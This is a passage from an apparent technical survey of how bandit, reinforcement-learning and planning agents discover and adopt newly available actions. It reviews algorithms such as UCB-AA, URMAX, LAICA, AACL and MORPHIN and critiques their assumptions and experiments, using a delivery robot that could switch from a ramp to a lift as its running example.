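2. The algorithm then screens the new arms at increasing levels of precision, $\Delta_p=1, \tfrac12, \tfrac14$ and so on. At each level it pulls every remaining new arm until the arm has had about $2\ln(c\,\Delta_p^2)/\Delta_p^2$ pulls, where $c$ is a constant set in advance. This puts a margin of about $\Delta_p/2$ on either side of the arm's average reward. The algorithm drops a new arm if the top of its range is no higher than the bottom of another arm's range.
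3. The new arms that survive join the old ones for two more phases, in which the algorithm can drop old arms as well.

Suppose the best old arm gives a reward 70% of the time and a new arm does so 20% of the time. At a precision of 1/4, their ranges are about 57.5–82.5% and 7.5–32.5%, so UCB-AA drops the new arm unless its early results were unusually lucky. If the new arm's reward rate were 65%, UCB-AA would keep it until the precision reached 1/32, which can take up to 64 times as many pulls. UCB-AA therefore tries every new arm but uses most of its pulls on arms that could plausibly be the best.

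Its regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{K\ln K\cdot T}$, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of arms that can appear during the run. With 100 arms and a million choices, the square root is about 21,000, or 0.02 per choice, and this average falls as the run gets longer. If $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, the bound becomes larger than $T$ and guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the result of Ghalme and colleagues.

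The proof assumes that the designer knows $K$, that arms never leave or change their average reward, and that arrivals don't depend on what the agent does. It also restricts how the best available reward can rise. Once an arm is recognizably worse than the best, later arrivals may increase the gap by at most a constant factor. The best available reward also must not rise too much within a round, because new arms are left out until the next round.

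The second condition excludes sudden large improvements early in a long round, and a new lift could be one. The robot would keep driving up the ramp until the round ended, and later rounds can be very long. Zheng and colleagues describe the condition as sufficient rather than necessary, so the algorithm might still do well in such cases, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Checking new arms adds regret even if none of them is good. Suppose the best arm is available from the start and $K$ clearly worse arms arrive at regular intervals. Zheng and colleagues prove that any algorithm that performs well across all problems of this kind must have regret of at least order $K\ln(T/K)$. The algorithm can't skip a new arm, because that arm is the best one in another problem that looks the same at first. If each new arm may be slightly better or slightly worse than the current best, the minimum worst-case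 regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. UCB-AA's bound exceeds this only by a logarithmic factor, so no other algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee.

The simulations give less reason to prefer UCB-AA. In runs of 60,000 choices with roughly 300 arrivals, it wasted fewer pulls on clearly inferior arms than UCB1 and other elimination methods. But its regret was only comparable to that of MOSS with each new arm added to its list, and MOSS did slightly better when many arms were nearly tied. Screening therefore seems most useful when keeping an arm under consideration is expensive, as with a drug candidate that needs repeated testing. The simulations also used a smaller value of $c$ than the proof requires, so they don't directly test the version that the guarantee covers.

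Problems with arriving arms differ from "sleeping bandits", in which arms from a fixed list become unavailable and later return, so an agent that has tried every arm never meets a new one.

### Searching for hidden actions

The agents above learn of an arm as soon as they can use it. In the MDPs with unawareness described earlier, the agent has to find missing actions with its explore action. Halpern and colleagues write $D(j,t)$ for the probability that the $t$-th search in a state finds a new action, given that $j$ actions are missing there and the first $t-1$ searches failed. They assume that having more missing actions never makes it harder to find one. The hardest case is then a single missing action, which an agent fails to find in $t$ searches with probability

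$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1-D(1,i)\big).$$

They ask when an agent can learn to play near-optimally in every MDP consistent with what it knows at the start. Playing near-optimally means that, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the agent's average reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of the best policy. They show that such learning is possible if the sum of $D(1,t)$ over all $t$ is infinite and, under some further conditions, impossible if the sum is finite.

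Because $1-x\le e^{-x}$, the chance of missing the action is at most $e^{-\sum D(1,i)}$. If the sum grows without limit, this chance shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite and no single search is certain to succeed, the chance never falls below some positive number, however long the agent searches.

The impossibility result needs four conditions:

- $D(1,t)<1$ for every $t$, since a search that is certain to succeed would settle the matter.
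- At least one action is undiscovered.
- The highest possible reward exceeds what the best policy using known actions earns, so that a missing action could matter.
- The agent knows of at least two states. If there is only one, the sum that must be finite is that of $D(j,t)$, where $j$ is the total number of missing actions.

If these conditions hold, there is a fixed gap that no algorithm can be sure to close, even if the agent knows how many actions exist, what the known ones do, and the maximum possible reward.

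Halpern and colleagues give an example with one state, one known action and one missing action, where $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)^2$. The chance of success is 1/4 on the first search, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The chance of still having found nothing after $t$ searches works out to

$$\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)},$$

which is always more than one half. The agent knows that a better action exists and exactly how much it pays. It still has less than an even chance of ever finding it, so on average it must give up at least half of the possible improvement.

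The table compares this case with two in which the sum is infinite. The last two columns give the number of searches that URMAX, Halpern and colleagues' learning algorithm, makes in a single-state problem. In these columns, $\delta$ is the acceptable overall probability of failure.

| $D(1,t)$ | Found within 10 searches | Found within 100 searches | URMAX searches, $\delta=0.05$ | URMAX searches, $\delta=0.005$ |
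|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 99.4% | 88 | 134 |
| $1/(t+1)$ | 91% | 99.0% | 121 | 1,220 |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | 45% | 49.5% | never enough | never enough |

After ten searches, the agent in the second row has done much better than the one in the first, but its odds get worse with each failure, so it needs far more searches to get close to certainty. How fast the sum grows determines how long learning takes. If it grows at least as fast as a multiple of $\ln t$, as in the first two rows, the required time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\delta$. If it grows only like $\ln(\ln t)$, the time is exponential in $1/\delta$.

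### How URMAX decides when to stop

URMAX builds on R-MAX, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002 for MDPs whose actions are all known. R-MAX treats any action it has not tried often enough in a given state as if it led to the highest possible reward. It computes the best policy under that assumption and follows it. Either the policy does well, or it leads the agent to try one of these actions. After enough tries, R-MAX replaces the optimistic assumption with what it has observed.

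URMAX treats the explore action in a similar way. At first it credits searching with the highest possible reward, which draws the agent into searching in every state it can reach. It stops in a given state after the smallest number of searches $M$ for which

$$\sum_{t=1}^{M} D(1,t)\ \ge\ \ln\frac{4N}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is now an upper limit on the number of states. It then sets the reward for searching there to minus infinity, so the agent never searches in that state again. With $N=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is $\ln 80\approx 4.38$, and at a constant 5% chance per search the agent needs $4.38/0.05$, or 88 searches after rounding up. The chance that it misses an existing action is then $0.95^{88}$, about 1.1%. With a limit of 100 states, it would make 180 searches in each.

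If the designer doesn't know the number of states, the number of actions or the highest reward, URMAX starts with low guesses and keeps raising them. Between increases, it follows its current policy for long enough that the extra exploration barely affects the average reward.

Discovering an action often takes fewer attempts than estimating its effects. URMAX tries an action at least $(4NT R_{\max}/\epsilon)^3$ times in each state before treating its estimate as reliable, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward, $\epsilon$ the acceptable shortfall and $T$ the time a good policy needs to reach its average reward. Even with $N=T=R_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this comes to 64,000 tries, compared with 88 searches to find the action. The number is this large because the proof is cautious, and an agent in practice would need far fewer tries.

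URMAX searches for new actions even when familiar ones work, so it can look for better ways to do a task. However, its rule for when to stop searching ignores how valuable a new action could be. Suppose that each search takes a robot one minute, and that a hidden lift would save it 4 minutes on every trip. If the robot is sure the lift exists and each search has a 5% chance of finding it, one search saves $0.05\times 4=0.2$ minutes per remaining trip on average. The search is therefore expected to save time overall if more than five trips remain. If the robot thinks there is only an even chance that the lift exists, more than ten trips must remain.

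Each failure also makes the lift less likely to exist. After 88 failures, a robot that initially gave the lift a 50% chance of existing should lower that to about 1%, and one more search is worthwhile only if the robot has more than about 460 trips left. A robot near the end of its working life should stop searching well before URMAX would, and one with thousands of trips ahead should search for longer.

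### Discovering how to walk

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), Rong, Halpern and Saxena applied URMAX to a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joint motors. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to its edge, 5 metres away. Each action was a sequence of four short movements lasting about half a second in total. Rong and colleagues counted an action as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall, and treated the robot as unaware of the useful actions it hadn't yet found.

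If each of six leg joints can take only two positions, there are $(2^6)^4$, or about 17 million, possible actions. With three positions, there are 282 billion. If the robot tests actions at random, its chance of finding a useful one doesn't fall with time, so the sum of these chances over time is infinite and the robot can learn in principle. But with one useful action left among 17 million, the URMAX rule with $N=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ requires more than 73 million searches. At half a second each, they would take over a year of simulated time.

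Rong and colleagues therefore also gave the robot hints from a human expert. The expert specified which way to move certain joints, provided an action for standing up, and told the robot that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. In theory, if a teacher keeps the chance of discovery above a fixed level, the learning time depends on the number of useful actions rather than the number of possible ones.

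Each setting had one 24-hour run. Random search found 131 useful actions with two joint positions and 89 with three, while the run with hints found 180. Across the three runs, the robot learned more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling, and in the fastest it walked backwards. The best gait from the run with hints covered about 24% more ground per action than the best gait from random search. With a simpler program that strung random actions together, the robot never travelled more than 0.34 metres before it fell.

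With one run per setting, chance may account for some of these differences. The run with hints also allowed finer ankle positions, so the hints may not explain all of the improvement. Bad hints made the robot do worse than random search. Still, the experiment shows that a robot can build a useful set of actions from a huge space of possible ones. But the robot's programmed actions couldn't take it to the edge, so this was a blocked task, and the experiment doesn't show whether the robot would have looked for a better gait if it could already walk.

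### Beliefs about an unforeseen action

A new action changes what an agent can be uncertain about. Before the robot learns of the lift, it has no belief about the lift's speed. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't produce one, because it works by ruling out possibilities the agent already considered.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for updating probabilities when new possibilities are added. They describe a state of the world by the outcome that each available action would have. With only the ramp, the robot might distinguish two states, one in which the ramp is on time (probability 0.7) and one in which it is late (0.3). When the robot learns of the lift, each state splits in two, depending on whether the lift is fast or slow. Under reverse Bayesianism, the robot keeps the ratio between its old probabilities, so the probabilities of the two states with the ramp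 on time still add up to 0.7, and those of the two with it late add up to 0.3. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it preserves probability ratios when possibilities are added, as Bayesian updating does for the remaining possibilities when others are ruled out.

The rule preserves what the agent has learned about its familiar actions, but it doesn't determine how likely the lift is to be fast. The robot could put that probability at 1% or 99% and still satisfy the rule. Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on this probability, so the uniform prior in the break-even example has to come from another source, such as experience with earlier new actions.

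Steele and Stefánsson (2021) object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that learning of a new possibility can rightly change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose our robot notices that another robot always reaches the upper floor early. It thought the other robot was equally likely to have a strong or an ordinary motor. Early arrivals are nine times as likely with a strong motor, so it now puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of one. Then it learns that there is a lift, which would explain the early arrivals equally well with either motor. The odds should move back towards even, but reverse Bayesianism would keep them at 9 to 1.

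A defender of the rule could reply that the robot has both learned of a possibility and reinterpreted old evidence, and that the rule applies only to the first step. This reply may save the rule, but it makes the rule less useful to an agent that discovers new actions, because the two steps will often happen together.

### What the models assume away

These results treat a new action as unrelated to familiar ones, except for the work of Qi and colleagues and the bound for lifelong MDPs in the next section. A person who has used other lifts would be unlikely to start with a uniform prior about a new one. The bandit models also limit the damage a trial can do, since a bad pull affects only one reward and the agent can continue, whereas a delivery robot that gets stuck in a lift may be unable to work for the rest of the day.

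The results on hidden actions assume that the missing actions were there from the start, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose action set keeps growing. With its limits fixed, URMAX permanently stops searching in a state after the required number of failures. If a hidden lift opens the day after the robot's 88th search, the robot won't find it.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent knows the discovery probability $D$, which URMAX takes as an input and uses to decide when to stop searching. Suppose the designer sets it to 5% per search, but the true figure is 0.5%. The agent still stops after 88 searches, but its chance of having missed an existing action is 64% rather than the intended 1.1%.

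An agent that has discovered many actions before could estimate how long the next search is likely to take, if it resembles the earlier ones. But the agent can't tell from failed searches alone whether an action is well hidden or doesn't exist. It also can't tell from them whether the sum of $D(1,t)$ is infinite, because that depends on the chances of success in searches it hasn't made yet.

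## Simulation experiments with reinforcement learners given new actions

Most of the algorithms in the previous section keep separate estimates for each action, so a new action only adds entries to a list. Many reinforcement learners instead store what they have learned in a neural network, which is harder to extend with a new action. Suppose the delivery robot's network takes in the camera picture and produces one score for each of four actions. The robot picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, a rule called softmax. At the foot of the ramp, a well-trained network might give the ramp a score of 6 and the other three actions a score of 0, so the robot takes the ramp 99% of the time. It can't take the lift until an engineer adds a fifth output for it.

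If the weights of the new output start close to zero, its score will be close to zero in every situation. The robot would then choose the lift about once in 407 visits to the ramp. An untrained robot, whose scores were all near zero, would choose it one time in five. The better the robot has learned its old route, the less often it tries a new one. The new output also hasn't been trained to reflect when the lift is useful, so the few trials come at arbitrary moments.

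Reusing an old output for a new action doesn't solve the problem. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, tested a network trained to choose actions using records of other learners' practice. Its success rate fell when they changed what each output did, even with the same number of actions. Training it on shuffled lists of actions didn't help.

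### Actions as points in a hidden space

The lifelong MDP of Chandak and colleagues represents every action that exists or could become available as a point $e$ in a $d$-dimensional space, so an agent can apply what it learned about old actions to new ones. The dimensions might be topic, difficulty and length for a tutorial video, or the change in position along each axis for a robot's movement. The agent sees only the actions' labels, not the points. Before any episode, the environment may add a batch of new actions, while the states, the rewards and the effects of old actions stay the same.

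The model assumes that nearby actions have similar effects:

$$\lVert P(\cdot\mid s,e_i)-P(\cdot\mid s,e_j)\rVert_1\le\rho\,\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert_1.$$

The left side adds up the differences between the two actions' outcome probabilities, and $\rho$ limits how fast these differences can grow with the distance between the actions. If $\rho=0.5$ and two actions are 0.1 apart, their outcome probabilities differ by at most 0.05 in total. Without some assumption like this, an agent could learn nothing about new actions from its experience with old ones.

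Chandak and colleagues use it to limit how much an agent loses because some actions aren't available yet. Let $E$ be the set of all possible actions and $A_k$ the set available after the $k$-th change. In the earlier notation for the best achievable reward, but with future rewards discounted by $\gamma$, the loss is limited by

$$V^*_{E}(s_0)-V^*_{A_k}(s_0)\;\le\;\epsilon_k\cdot\frac{\gamma\rho R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

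where $s_0$ is the starting state and every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The main text of the paper defines $\epsilon_k$ by the distances between available actions, which can't be what the theorem needs. A robot with two almost identical actions would have a tiny $\epsilon_k$ even if it lacked every useful movement. The proof instead uses the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one, and the bound makes sense with that definition.

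With $\gamma=0.9$, $\rho=0.5$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon_k=0.1$, the bound is $0.9\times0.5\times0.1/0.01=4.5$, while total discounted reward can range from −10 to 10. If new actions fill the gaps until $\epsilon_k=0.05$, the bound falls to 2.25. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the other original values, the bound is 495, although the best and worst possible totals are only 200 apart. At this $\gamma$, the theorem is informative only if $\rho\epsilon_k$ is below about 0.02.

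If new actions keep arriving from every part of the space, $\epsilon_k$ shrinks towards zero and each later batch tends to add less. Chandak and colleagues take this as a reason to build on the existing policy after each change rather than start again. They don't expect their method to work well when new actions are unrelated to earlier ones. A lift is a harder case for this reason, because it may be far from every driving command the robot has used.

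### How LAICA learns what new actions do

Their algorithm, LAICA (lifelong adaptation and improvement for changing actions), divides the policy into two parts. The first part takes the current state and outputs a point in a learned version of the action space. The second part maps that point to one of the available actions. Only the second part has to grow when the action set does. After each expansion, LAICA goes through four steps:

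1. It adds weights for the new actions to the second part and keeps everything it has learned so far.
2. It takes random actions from the whole available set, and records the state before each action, the action and the state after.
3. It trains another network to look at the two states and output a point from which the second part can work out which action the agent took. Actions with similar effects tend to end up close together.
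4. It freezes the second part and trains the first with a policy gradient method, which makes choices more likely if they led to more reward.

In the third step, LAICA maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\hat\phi(a\mid\hat e)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\varphi(\hat e\mid s,s')\,\|\,P(\hat e)\big).$$

Here $\varphi$ is the network that turns two states into a point $\hat e$, and $\hat\phi$ is the mapping from points to actions. The first term is higher when the mapping recovers the right action. The KL term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the space compact by penalizing points for straying from a standard bell-shaped distribution $P$.

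The first three steps use no reward, so a robot could carry them out overnight with no task. The lack of reward also limits what the robot can learn from them. Suppose taking the ramp and taking the lift each count as one action, and both leave the robot on the upper landing. The recorded states are the same for both, so the third step can't distinguish the slow route from the fast one. The robot might choose between them more or less at random even after the fourth step. The lifelong MDP excludes this case by making reward depend only on the state, but it is a common kind of improvable task, since many new tools do an old job with less time or effort.

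### The LAICA experiments

Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA in three simulations. In the first, an agent moved through a maze using eight thrusters that could each be on or off, giving $2^8=256$ actions. It received a small penalty at each step and a reward for reaching a fixed goal. In the other two, the agent made recommendations to simulated users of Adobe products. In one, it chose from 1,498 software tutorials, and the model of user behaviour was built from 29 million clicks. In the other, it chose from 1,843 tools inside an editing program, and the model was built from 1.75 billion clicks. In each simulation, the researchers split the actions at random into five equal batches. The agent started with one batch and received another at regular intervals.

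The maze was probably an improvable task from the start. If all eight thrusters are equally strong, opposite ones cancel out, so the 256 settings produce only 81 different movements. A random first batch of about 51 settings would usually include movements in every general direction, and later batches would mostly allow more direct paths.

Chandak and colleagues compared two versions of LAICA with two baselines. One baseline restarted from scratch after every expansion, and the other kept its network and added outputs for the new actions. The researchers tried 200 combinations of settings for each algorithm and reported the best, with 10 runs each. The better version of LAICA did almost twice as well as either baseline on all three tasks. The baseline with added outputs preserved its old policy but made poor use of new actions, and in the maze it failed altogether on some runs.

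However, LAICA was already ahead before the first expansion. Its learned action space speeds up learning even when the action set is fixed, so only part of its advantage can come from how it handles new actions. Comparing it with a baseline that used the same kind of action space but skipped the random trials after each expansion would show how much those trials contribute.

Performance can drop after new actions are added, because the agent may at first use them at the wrong times. LAICA's adaptation phase is meant to reduce this drop, but it requires a lot of random behaviour. In the maze, LAICA used 500 random trajectories of up to 150 steps after each change. That is up to 75,000 steps, or nearly 300 tries per action when all 256 actions are available.

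This would be costly with real customers. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, an overview of Adobe's work, warn that people stop paying attention if they see recommendations too often. They also argue that a company should never deploy a policy that does worse over the long term than the one it replaces. Their way to check this is to estimate a new policy's results from old records, giving each recorded recommendation a weight of

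$$\frac{\text{probability under the new policy}}{\text{probability under the old policy}}.$$

A newly added product had zero probability of being shown in the past, so old records can't be used to estimate how well it would do. Someone has to show it to users first.

### Action-adaptive continual learning

Action-adaptive continual learning (AACL), the 2025 method of Pan and colleagues, builds on the same idea but is also meant to handle the loss of actions. In one of their examples, a hardware fault stops a cleaning robot from driving forward until it is repaired. The robot should adapt to the fault without forgetting how to drive forward.

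Each time the action set changes, the agent begins a separate exploration stage. It takes 10,000 random steps without reward and trains an encoder and a decoder on the results. The encoder turns a pair of successive states into a point, and the decoder turns the point into a probability for each action. The agent then learns a policy that outputs points, which the decoder translates into actions.

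When actions arrive, AACL adds units to the decoder, and when actions disappear, it blocks the corresponding outputs. It then retrains the encoder freely but constrains the decoder by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\sum_k F_k^j\big(\delta_k-\delta_k^j\big)^2.$$

Here $\delta_k$ is a decoder weight, $\delta_k^j$ is its value after training with an earlier action set $j$, and $F_k^j$ estimates how much the weight mattered for that set. The penalty therefore discourages changes to important weights while letting others adapt. Without it, AACL's average score in the simplest environment fell from 0.90 to 0.86 when actions were being added, and from 0.80 to 0.73 when they were being removed.

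Pan and colleagues used three environments, each with three action sets:

- In MiniGrid, an agent crosses an empty room to a goal. It has three actions (turn left, turn right and go forward), then five with sideways steps, then seven with diagonal ones.
- In Bigfish, a fish grows by eating smaller fish. It can stay still or move up and down, then also left and right, then diagonally.
- In Atlantis, the player defends a city with cannons. It can wait or fire the central cannon, and then gains the side cannons one at a time.

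The researchers avoided games that could become impossible to finish if an action were removed, and games in which extra actions might have no visible effect. Most of the tasks they kept were therefore ones that agents could already finish but could do better with new actions.

The table gives the average score over all three action sets at the end of training, for runs in which the sets grew (expansion) or shrank (contraction). The last column gives the score of an agent that had all three action sets throughout, which Pan and colleagues treat as an upper limit.

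| Environment and change | AACL | Ordinary continued training | Best of the six other methods | Access to all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, expansion | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MiniGrid, contraction | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Bigfish, expansion | 18.3 | 15.1 | 17.7 | 24.8 |
| Bigfish, contraction | 10.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 24.8 |
| Atlantis, expansion | 59,498 | 51,312 | 51,312 | 296,949 |
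| Atlantis, contraction | 32,818 | 2,913 | 19,541 | 296,949 |

AACL has the highest average in every row apart from the upper limit, but its lead is much smaller under expansion. In Bigfish, the margins of error under expansion are ±1.2 for AACL and ±4.8 for the runner-up, so the difference may be due to chance. The six other methods had an advantage because Pan and colleagues gave them outputs for the largest action set from the start. These results are stronger evidence that AACL helps agents cope with lost actions than that it helps them use new ones.

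The scores also don't show whether the agents adopted the new actions. In MiniGrid, training AACL with three actions raised its score on the five-action version by 0.88 before it had trained with the two added sideways steps. An agent can reach any goal in an empty room by turning and going forward, so one that ignored the sideways steps could still do well. Counting how often each agent used the new actions, and measuring whether they shortened its path, would be more informative.

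Pan and colleagues also had AACL explore with its previous policy instead of at random. Its score fell from 0.80 to 0.67 under contraction, but only from 0.90 to 0.88 under expansion, a difference within the margins of error. They suggest that the old policy gives the agent a biased sample of what its actions do. This bias might be expected to matter most under expansion, because the old policy was learned without the new actions. The drop there may have been small because the later training stage makes up for the missing trials, or because good scores in this environment hardly depend on the new actions.

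Random exploration is practical here because the action sets are small. In 10,000 steps, an agent choosing at random tries each of seven actions about 1,400 times on average, but it would try each of 10,000 products in a shop only about once. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their exploration policy may not suit more complex action sets and suggest that curiosity-driven methods could replace it.

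One of their formal assumptions would rule out adopting new actions. It requires the best policy to choose each shared action with the same probability before and after a change. In an expansion, all the old actions are shared and their probabilities already add up to 1, so every new action must have probability 0. A robot whose best route changes from the ramp to the lift violates this condition. AACL doesn't use the assumption, but the assumption can't be part of a general account of tasks where new actions can improve performance.

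### Using unfamiliar actions without retraining

A learner can skip the trial phase if it has other evidence of what a new action does. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent observations of each action in a separate setting. For a tool in a physics puzzle, these were the paths of test balls that hit the tool from various directions. For a building block, they were pictures from several angles. One network compresses the observations of action $i$ into a description $c_i$, and another gives the action a score $f(c_i,s)$ in state $s$. The agent then chooses with probability

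$$\pi(a_i\mid s,\mathcal A)=\frac{e^{f(c_i,s)}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal A}e^{f(c_j,s)}}.$$

Since the same network scores every action, an unfamiliar tool gets a sensible score if its description resembles those of useful tools. The agent trained with a different random selection of actions in each episode, which kept it from relying on only a few. When it could use all the training actions in every episode, it did better in training but worse with new actions.

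Jain and colleagues tested the agent on puzzles with 2,111 tools, towers built from 810 shapes, mazes with 1,024 movement routines and a simulated shop with 10,000 products. They held back about a quarter of the actions for the final test. On one of the puzzles, the agent could use unseen tools immediately, while a new policy needed about 3 million steps of training to do as well, and an ordinary policy with a new final layer needed over 1 million. Success declined gradually as the new tools became less like the old ones, but the agent still solved some puzzles with entirely new types of tool, such as fans and conveyor belts.

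This is a substantial saving, but most of the tests gave the agent only unseen actions, so it had to use a new one or fail. Jain and colleagues did mix seen and unseen tools in one test, and success fell as the share of unseen tools grew. They measured whether the agent solved the puzzle, which doesn't show whether it would choose a better new tool over an adequate old one. They also supplied the observations themselves and left gathering them autonomously to future work.

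Sinii and colleagues tell the agent which actions are available but not what they do. Their system, Headless-AD, gives each action a random vector and replaces all the vectors at every training step. The vectors therefore carry no information about the actions' effects, which the network has to infer from the record of earlier actions and rewards. The network's input begins with a list of the available actions' vectors. The network outputs a vector, and the agent favours actions whose vectors are similar to it.

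Headless-AD, a neural network, learned from records of Thompson sampling on bandits with 4 to 20 arms. Without further training, it did about as well as Thompson sampling on bandits with up to 50 arms. In a grid with a hidden goal to find, it trained with 50 movement routines and then did about as well with 75 new ones and with all 125 together. So a network can learn a way of exploring that carries over to actions it has never used.

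However, the list of actions stayed the same throughout each test. Every arm was equally unfamiliar at the first step, so the agent had no established favourite to give up. Adding a vector to the list halfway through a 300-step bandit, after the agent had settled on an arm, would be closer to opening a lift beside a working ramp. The network might ignore the new action, because its training records contain no actions added partway through.

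### Deciding how much to explore after a change

A simpler approach is to keep an ordinary learner and change when it explores. Many learners use an $\epsilon$-greedy rule, which takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action the learner currently rates highest. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the distance in the earlier bound.) With five actions and $\epsilon=1\%$, a robot between the ramp and the lift would try the lift on average once in 500 visits if it currently rated another action higher.

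*Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Adaptive ε-Greedy Exploration* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more selective rule, which adjusts the probability of exploring to the state and directs exploration at actions the agent has seldom tried. If our robot always picked its least-tried action when it explored, it would try the lift on about one visit in 100 until it had tried the lift as often as its other actions. If it also raised $\epsilon$ to 50% near the lift, it would try the lift on about half of its visits.

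Ding and colleagues designed the rule for problems in which both states and actions increase. Pan and colleagues object that it doesn't apply when the states stay the same and actions disappear. A new action in a familiar place could also be a problem for rules of this type. If the robot set $\epsilon$ only by how well it knew the corridor, it would explore least where the lift had just opened. The rule has to account for untried actions as well as unfamiliar states.

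The most direct recent test of renewed exploration comes from de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*. Their learner, MORPHIN, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. It sets its rate of exploration by

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\min}+(1-\epsilon_{\min})\,e^{-\kappa n},$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes since the last reset and $\kappa$ controls how fast exploration declines. When a new action arrives, MORPHIN adds entries of zero to the table and resets $n$ to zero, so $\epsilon$ returns to 1 and the agent acts at random for an episode. It keeps its old estimates, and learns faster whenever an outcome differs greatly from what it expected.

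With $\epsilon_{\min}=0.01$ and $\kappa=0.02$, $\epsilon$ is about 1.2% after 300 episodes. A learner with five actions would then pick a new one by random exploration about once in 400 steps, compared with once in five steps right after a reset.

Whether a learner tries a new action can also depend on where its designer put zero on the reward scale, when the new action's value starts at zero. In de la Rosa and colleagues' grid, reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, so familiar moves on a good path have positive values and a new action looks worse than they do. The delivery robot's rewards are negative, and its ramp trip has a value of −10. If the lift's value started at zero, the lift would look better than the ramp, and even a robot that never explored at random would try it on its next trip.

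In each of the 1,000 runs of the main test of new actions, the agent learned to cross a grid for 300 episodes and then gained a "jump" action for the last 100. MORPHIN found a better path that used the jump, while an ordinary learner whose exploration had declined on schedule kept its old, longer path. The paper also reports a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency, from 40,684 steps to 23,292, but that was in a separate test in which the goal moved and the actions stayed the same. MORPHIN also differs from the ordinary learner in its learning speed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resetting exploration.

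For other changes, MORPHIN tracks the total reward per episode and resets exploration if it departs far enough from its running average. This can't detect a new lift, because a robot's reward stays the same while it keeps using the ramp. MORPHIN needs a signal that an action has been added, or at least a check for whether its table has grown. The detector had a similar weakness in a traffic-light simulation. It responded when traffic became heavier, and the agent then received more aggressive signal settings to deal with the congestion. When traffic later became lighter, the detector missed the change because the new rewards were within the range of earlier ones.

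A full reset also wastes a lot of exploration when the new action is useless. If new actions arrived often, an agent that returned to random behaviour each time could spend most of its time exploring, much as UCB1 does when a new arm arrives at every step.

### Who starts the exploration

These experiments show that a learner can make good use of a new action once it has suitable information about it. They are weaker evidence on whether the learner would seek that information. The experimenters announce every new action, so the learner does not have to discover that it exists. In LAICA and AACL, the learner then tries new actions during a fixed random phase, and in MORPHIN it does so after a reset. An agent that follows such a schedule explores after a change whether or not exploration is likely to be worthwhile. Jain and colleagues collect the observations of new actions themselves.

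The reward function also stays fixed when actions arrive, and most of the learners still have long training runs left. Nobody tested whether an agent tries new actions less when little time remains or when a bad trial would do more harm, so the results don't show whether agents judge what a trial is worth or follow a fixed routine.

The baselines are closer to a test of opportunity-seeking, because nothing made them explore more after the change. Chandak and colleagues' baseline with added outputs made poor use of the new actions, and de la Rosa and colleagues' ordinary learner kept to its old path. The familiar actions still worked in both cases, so this is some evidence that standard reinforcement learners don't reliably take up better options when nothing forces them to. But neither paper reports how often its baseline tried the new actions. The learner with added outputs may have tried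 them many times without learning when they were useful, which would be a failure of adoption rather than of trial.

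## Planning systems when a new action becomes possible

A planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions before the robot starts moving. It relies on a written description of each action, so it can use a new one without the random trials that LAICA needed. The description has three parts. *Preconditions* are facts that must hold before the robot can take the action, *effects* are the facts that change when it does, and *cost* is what the action uses up, such as time. For the lift, an engineer might write:

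- Preconditions: the robot is in the lobby, and the lift is running.
- Effects: the robot is on the upper landing and no longer in the lobby.
- Cost: 5 minutes.

The 1-minute drive to the lobby brings the trip to 6 minutes. The planner searches for the fastest sequence of actions that ends with the parcel upstairs and in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken.

Adding an action gives the planner many more sequences to consider. If a robot with four actions gains a fifth, riding a lift, about 89% of all possible ten-step sequences include the new action at least once. Preconditions rule out most of these, since the robot can only ride the lift from the lobby, but the search for the best plan may still take longer.

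None of this affects a plan the robot has already made. Suppose the robot planned its ramp route last month, repeats it for every parcel, and plans again only when a step fails. The ramp keeps working, so the robot never plans again and never takes the lift, even though its planner would choose the lift if it ran again. Replanning before every trip would solve the problem for one robot with a simple map, but it takes a lot of computation when the world changes quickly or the search is long.

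### Checking a plan during execution

Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, looked for a method that takes less computation than constant replanning. They had worked with teams of soccer-playing robots, which observe the field about ten times a second and could replan each time. They check separately whether a plan is *valid*, meaning it still reaches the goal, and whether it is *optimal*, meaning it does so at least as efficiently as any other valid plan.

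Since the 1970s, programs have checked whether their plans are still valid. Fritz and McIlraith describe the method as *regression*, which works backwards from the goal to find what must be true before each step. For example, climbing the ramp will get the parcel upstairs if the robot starts at the foot of the ramp with the parcel on board and the ramp is open. The planner attaches such a condition to every step. During execution, the program finds the latest step whose condition holds and continues from there, replanning only if no condition holds. If someone carries the robot to the top of the ramp, it skips the climb, but it doesn't react to lucky changes that lie off its planned route.

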